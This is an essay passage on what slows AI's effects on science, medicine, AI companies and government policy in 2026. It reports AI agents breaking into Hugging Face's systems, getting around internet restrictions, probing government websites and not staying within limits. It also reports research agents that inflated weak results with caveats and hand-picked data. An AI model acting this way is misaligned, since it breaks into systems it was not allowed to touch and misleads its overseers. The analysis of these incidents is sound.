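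Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on work closer to a researcher's job. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing for experiments and full access to the web, but couldn't look up the answers because they hadn't been published. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

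The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started well, proposing directions much like those the authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and treated the failures as findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, even though their instructions encouraged them to use it.

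Lack of acceptance can't explain much of this, because the researchers had handed over the entire project. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and after months on the same question they may have preferred their own approach. But the agents had also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, and this self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision. The AI reviewers raised many of the same problems the human reviewers later did, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running a better experiment.

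Two papers are a very small sample. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are among the study's leaders, acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. The team also repeated one of the two tests with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software, and it failed in nearly all the same ways. Companies have released stronger models since, so the result describes mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

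Conference reviewers might have been easier to satisfy than the original authors. NeurIPS has twice sent the same papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. The conference would have rejected about half of the papers it accepted if it had repeated the process. In 2025 ACL, a leading conference on language research, accepted a paper by a system called Zochi into its main proceedings. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer reviewers. AI conferences may therefore accept some machine-made research before machines can do it reliably, and the main limit in this field in mid-2026 was technical.

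### Proofs, patients and scans

In mathematics, the main limit has moved from producing proofs to understanding them, and understanding them requires mathematicians' time and interest. Mathematicians' anger at the AI companies may reduce cooperation, but it hasn't stopped machine-made theorems from becoming usable.

The pace of work on living things still depends mainly on physical limits, since drug trials take far longer than regulatory review. Amodei's view fits this field best, because these limits slow even very capable systems at first, but better drugs could later shorten the trials.

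Medical imaging is harder to classify. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The British magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since hired 55% more radiologists while adopting more than 250 AI models, mostly for radiology. This shows that a hospital can adopt the technology without replacing people, but the hiring figures aren't enough to explain why. The programs may do only part of a radiologist's job, demand for scans may have grown, or a doctor may still have to read the result to satisfy the law or patients.

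### Inside the AI companies

AI companies face few outside obstacles when they automate their own research. They don't need an ethics committee's approval to let a model rewrite their software, and the managers who decide how much to delegate usually want more automation. If social limits were the main cause of delay in other fields, we would expect work to change much faster at AI companies.

AI's role in AI research has grown faster than it would if adoption took decades. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks.

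These are the companies' own claims, though, and both sell the models they describe. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, and people still supervised that work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page safety document for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't mention the training work. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' error is a good reason to want outside evidence.

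Even taken at face value, 26% is far from full automation. If Claude's share of the work had taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, research would go only about 35% faster.

The companies are also an imperfect test of what happens without social limits, because much of their work is unusually easy to automate. For example, a machine trying to make a model run faster can measure the result of each attempt and keep improving it. AI as Normal Technology predicts rapid progress on such tasks but questions whether it will extend to research in general. Kirgis and colleagues' agents fit this pattern, since they could do the engineering but couldn't judge whether the research was any good. Because the companies have both permission and easily checked work, their speed doesn't show how fast a hospital or ministry would move with permission alone.

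### Why companies paused in 2026

The companies can also choose to hold back, as some did in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests with outside parties and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

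In September, OpenAI announced another, broader pause, which covered all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them that involved tools such as a web browser. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) attributes the pause to an agent that got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that the company had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests.

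Safety failures explain these decisions better than public pressure does. Each decision followed a specific failure, and the companies tied restarting to better safeguards, not to public approval. Poll results barely changed that autumn. A US senator opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, but the first pause had already ended. Fear of lawsuits, regulation or lost customers may still have made the companies more cautious, and they would have had little reason to say so.

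By the definitions used here, the pauses mostly reflect a technical limit. The models were useful but not reliable enough to leave unsupervised. If OpenAI had known how to keep its agents within bounds, it would presumably have carried on. People decided to stop, but they did so because of what the machines couldn't yet do, as a hospital would have if it had turned down Epic's sepsis tool.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate internationally. Coordinated slowing would be a social limit, because companies would hold back work they were able to do. Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that. Neither promise requires a company to train its models more slowly.

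### Does rivalry wear down refusal?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Anthropic seems to have accepted this reasoning in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it wouldn't pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Rivalry didn't stop it from pausing some of its training six months later in response to a particular danger.

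Narayanan and Kapoor argue that competition doesn't always favour reckless companies. They describe Waymo as the most careful and most successful self-driving car company. Cruise, which was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit after neglecting safety. They also point to the steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where companies skimped on safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

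The car companies competed under regulators who could take their cars off the road. American AI companies don't need a licence to train a model, so a careless one can keep its lead until something goes badly wrong. No regulator has authority over competing countries, and fear of foreign rivals may stop a government from blocking advanced AI, as Chalmers's audience at West Point expected. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that countries gained power from past technologies mainly by spreading them through their economies, not by inventing them first. A government that believed him would press its hospitals and factories to use AI, as well as fund the companies that build it.

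Competition can also increase the use of machines without speeding up anything useful. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happens in law and scientific research, where people use their extra productivity to outdo one another. If every scientist uses AI to write twice as many grant applications and the budget stays the same, each has about the same chance of funding, and reviewers have twice as much to read. A scientist who objected to using AI would still feel pressure to use it.

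Competition puts much less pressure on governments. Claimants can't switch to a better benefits office, and a parliament has no competitor in passing laws. But ministers do have budgets to cut and queues to shorten, which helps explain why governments have automated claims processing much more readily than policy-making.

### Policy-making

Governments have given more authority to simple machines than to the most capable ones, which suggests that capability does not decide how much they delegate. Robodebt used simple arithmetic to raise debts against hundreds of thousands of people. Language models can draft a regulation in minutes but have no power to issue one. Even Albania's virtual minister was legally only a tool for processing data.

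One reason is that a simple program applies rules that a parliament or ministry has already made, so officials can claim that people took the important decision. The program's behaviour is also easier to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor found that most decisions about individuals use old, simple methods for much the same reason. A language model that drafts a regulation may make new choices that nobody can predict.

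Technical limits still matter in drafting regulations. No one knows whether a regulation written mostly by a model would survive in court as often as one written by experienced lawyers, or work as well afterwards. Better models might not improve policy forecasts much. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because so much of the outcome depends on chance. If that also applies to the effects of a new tax, a much more capable model would give a minister only slightly better advice. The prediction could be wrong, but testing it would take years of comparing forecasts with results.

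In policy-making, technical limits and the time people have for review restrict how much drafting a ministry can safely hand over to machines. Law and legitimacy keep the final decision with people, because accurate forecasts don't give a machine the authority to choose between people's interests. Better models will probably ease the restrictions on drafting, but the final decision could stay with people even if models become far better than today's.

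### If science speeds up and policy-making doesn't

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while legislatures work at about the same speed as before.

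Suppose an industry brings out a new family of solvents every seven years, which is about the average time it has taken to set an American workplace safety standard. If regulators start work on a standard when one family appears, they will finish at about the time the next one does. If AI cuts the industry's cycle to one year, workers will have used six more families before the first standard takes effect. Regulators would be working as fast as before, but their rule would cover a solvent that factories might already have stopped using.

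The gap's effect depends on whether a product needs approval before sale. Many consumer goods don't, so faster science exposes people to more products that nobody has regulated. New drugs have to wait for review. If a regulator receives three times as many applications and can't review them faster, it still protects patients from bad drugs but keeps good ones from them for longer. People may then blame the regulator for delays caused by the increase in discoveries, and become more willing to let machines review applications.

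The gap needn't grow as fast as science does. Some laws cover inventions their drafters never imagined, such as laws that impose a general duty to sell safe products or to pay for the harm those products cause. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology brings its benefits and risks when people deploy it, so slow diffusion gives governments time to respond. Their argument is weakest for research inside AI companies. If capabilities improve rapidly there but spread slowly elsewhere, outsiders may see little change until the systems are already very powerful. The incidents of 2026 also happened during testing and training, before the companies had released anything.

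Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's 26% isn't directly comparable, because the company used its own definition and measured it with its own models, but it shows why annual reviews could come too late. Agreeing on a trigger early lets a parliament debate its response before the need is urgent. The trigger would still depend on honest figures from the companies, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a company may not want to publish them if its rivals don't.
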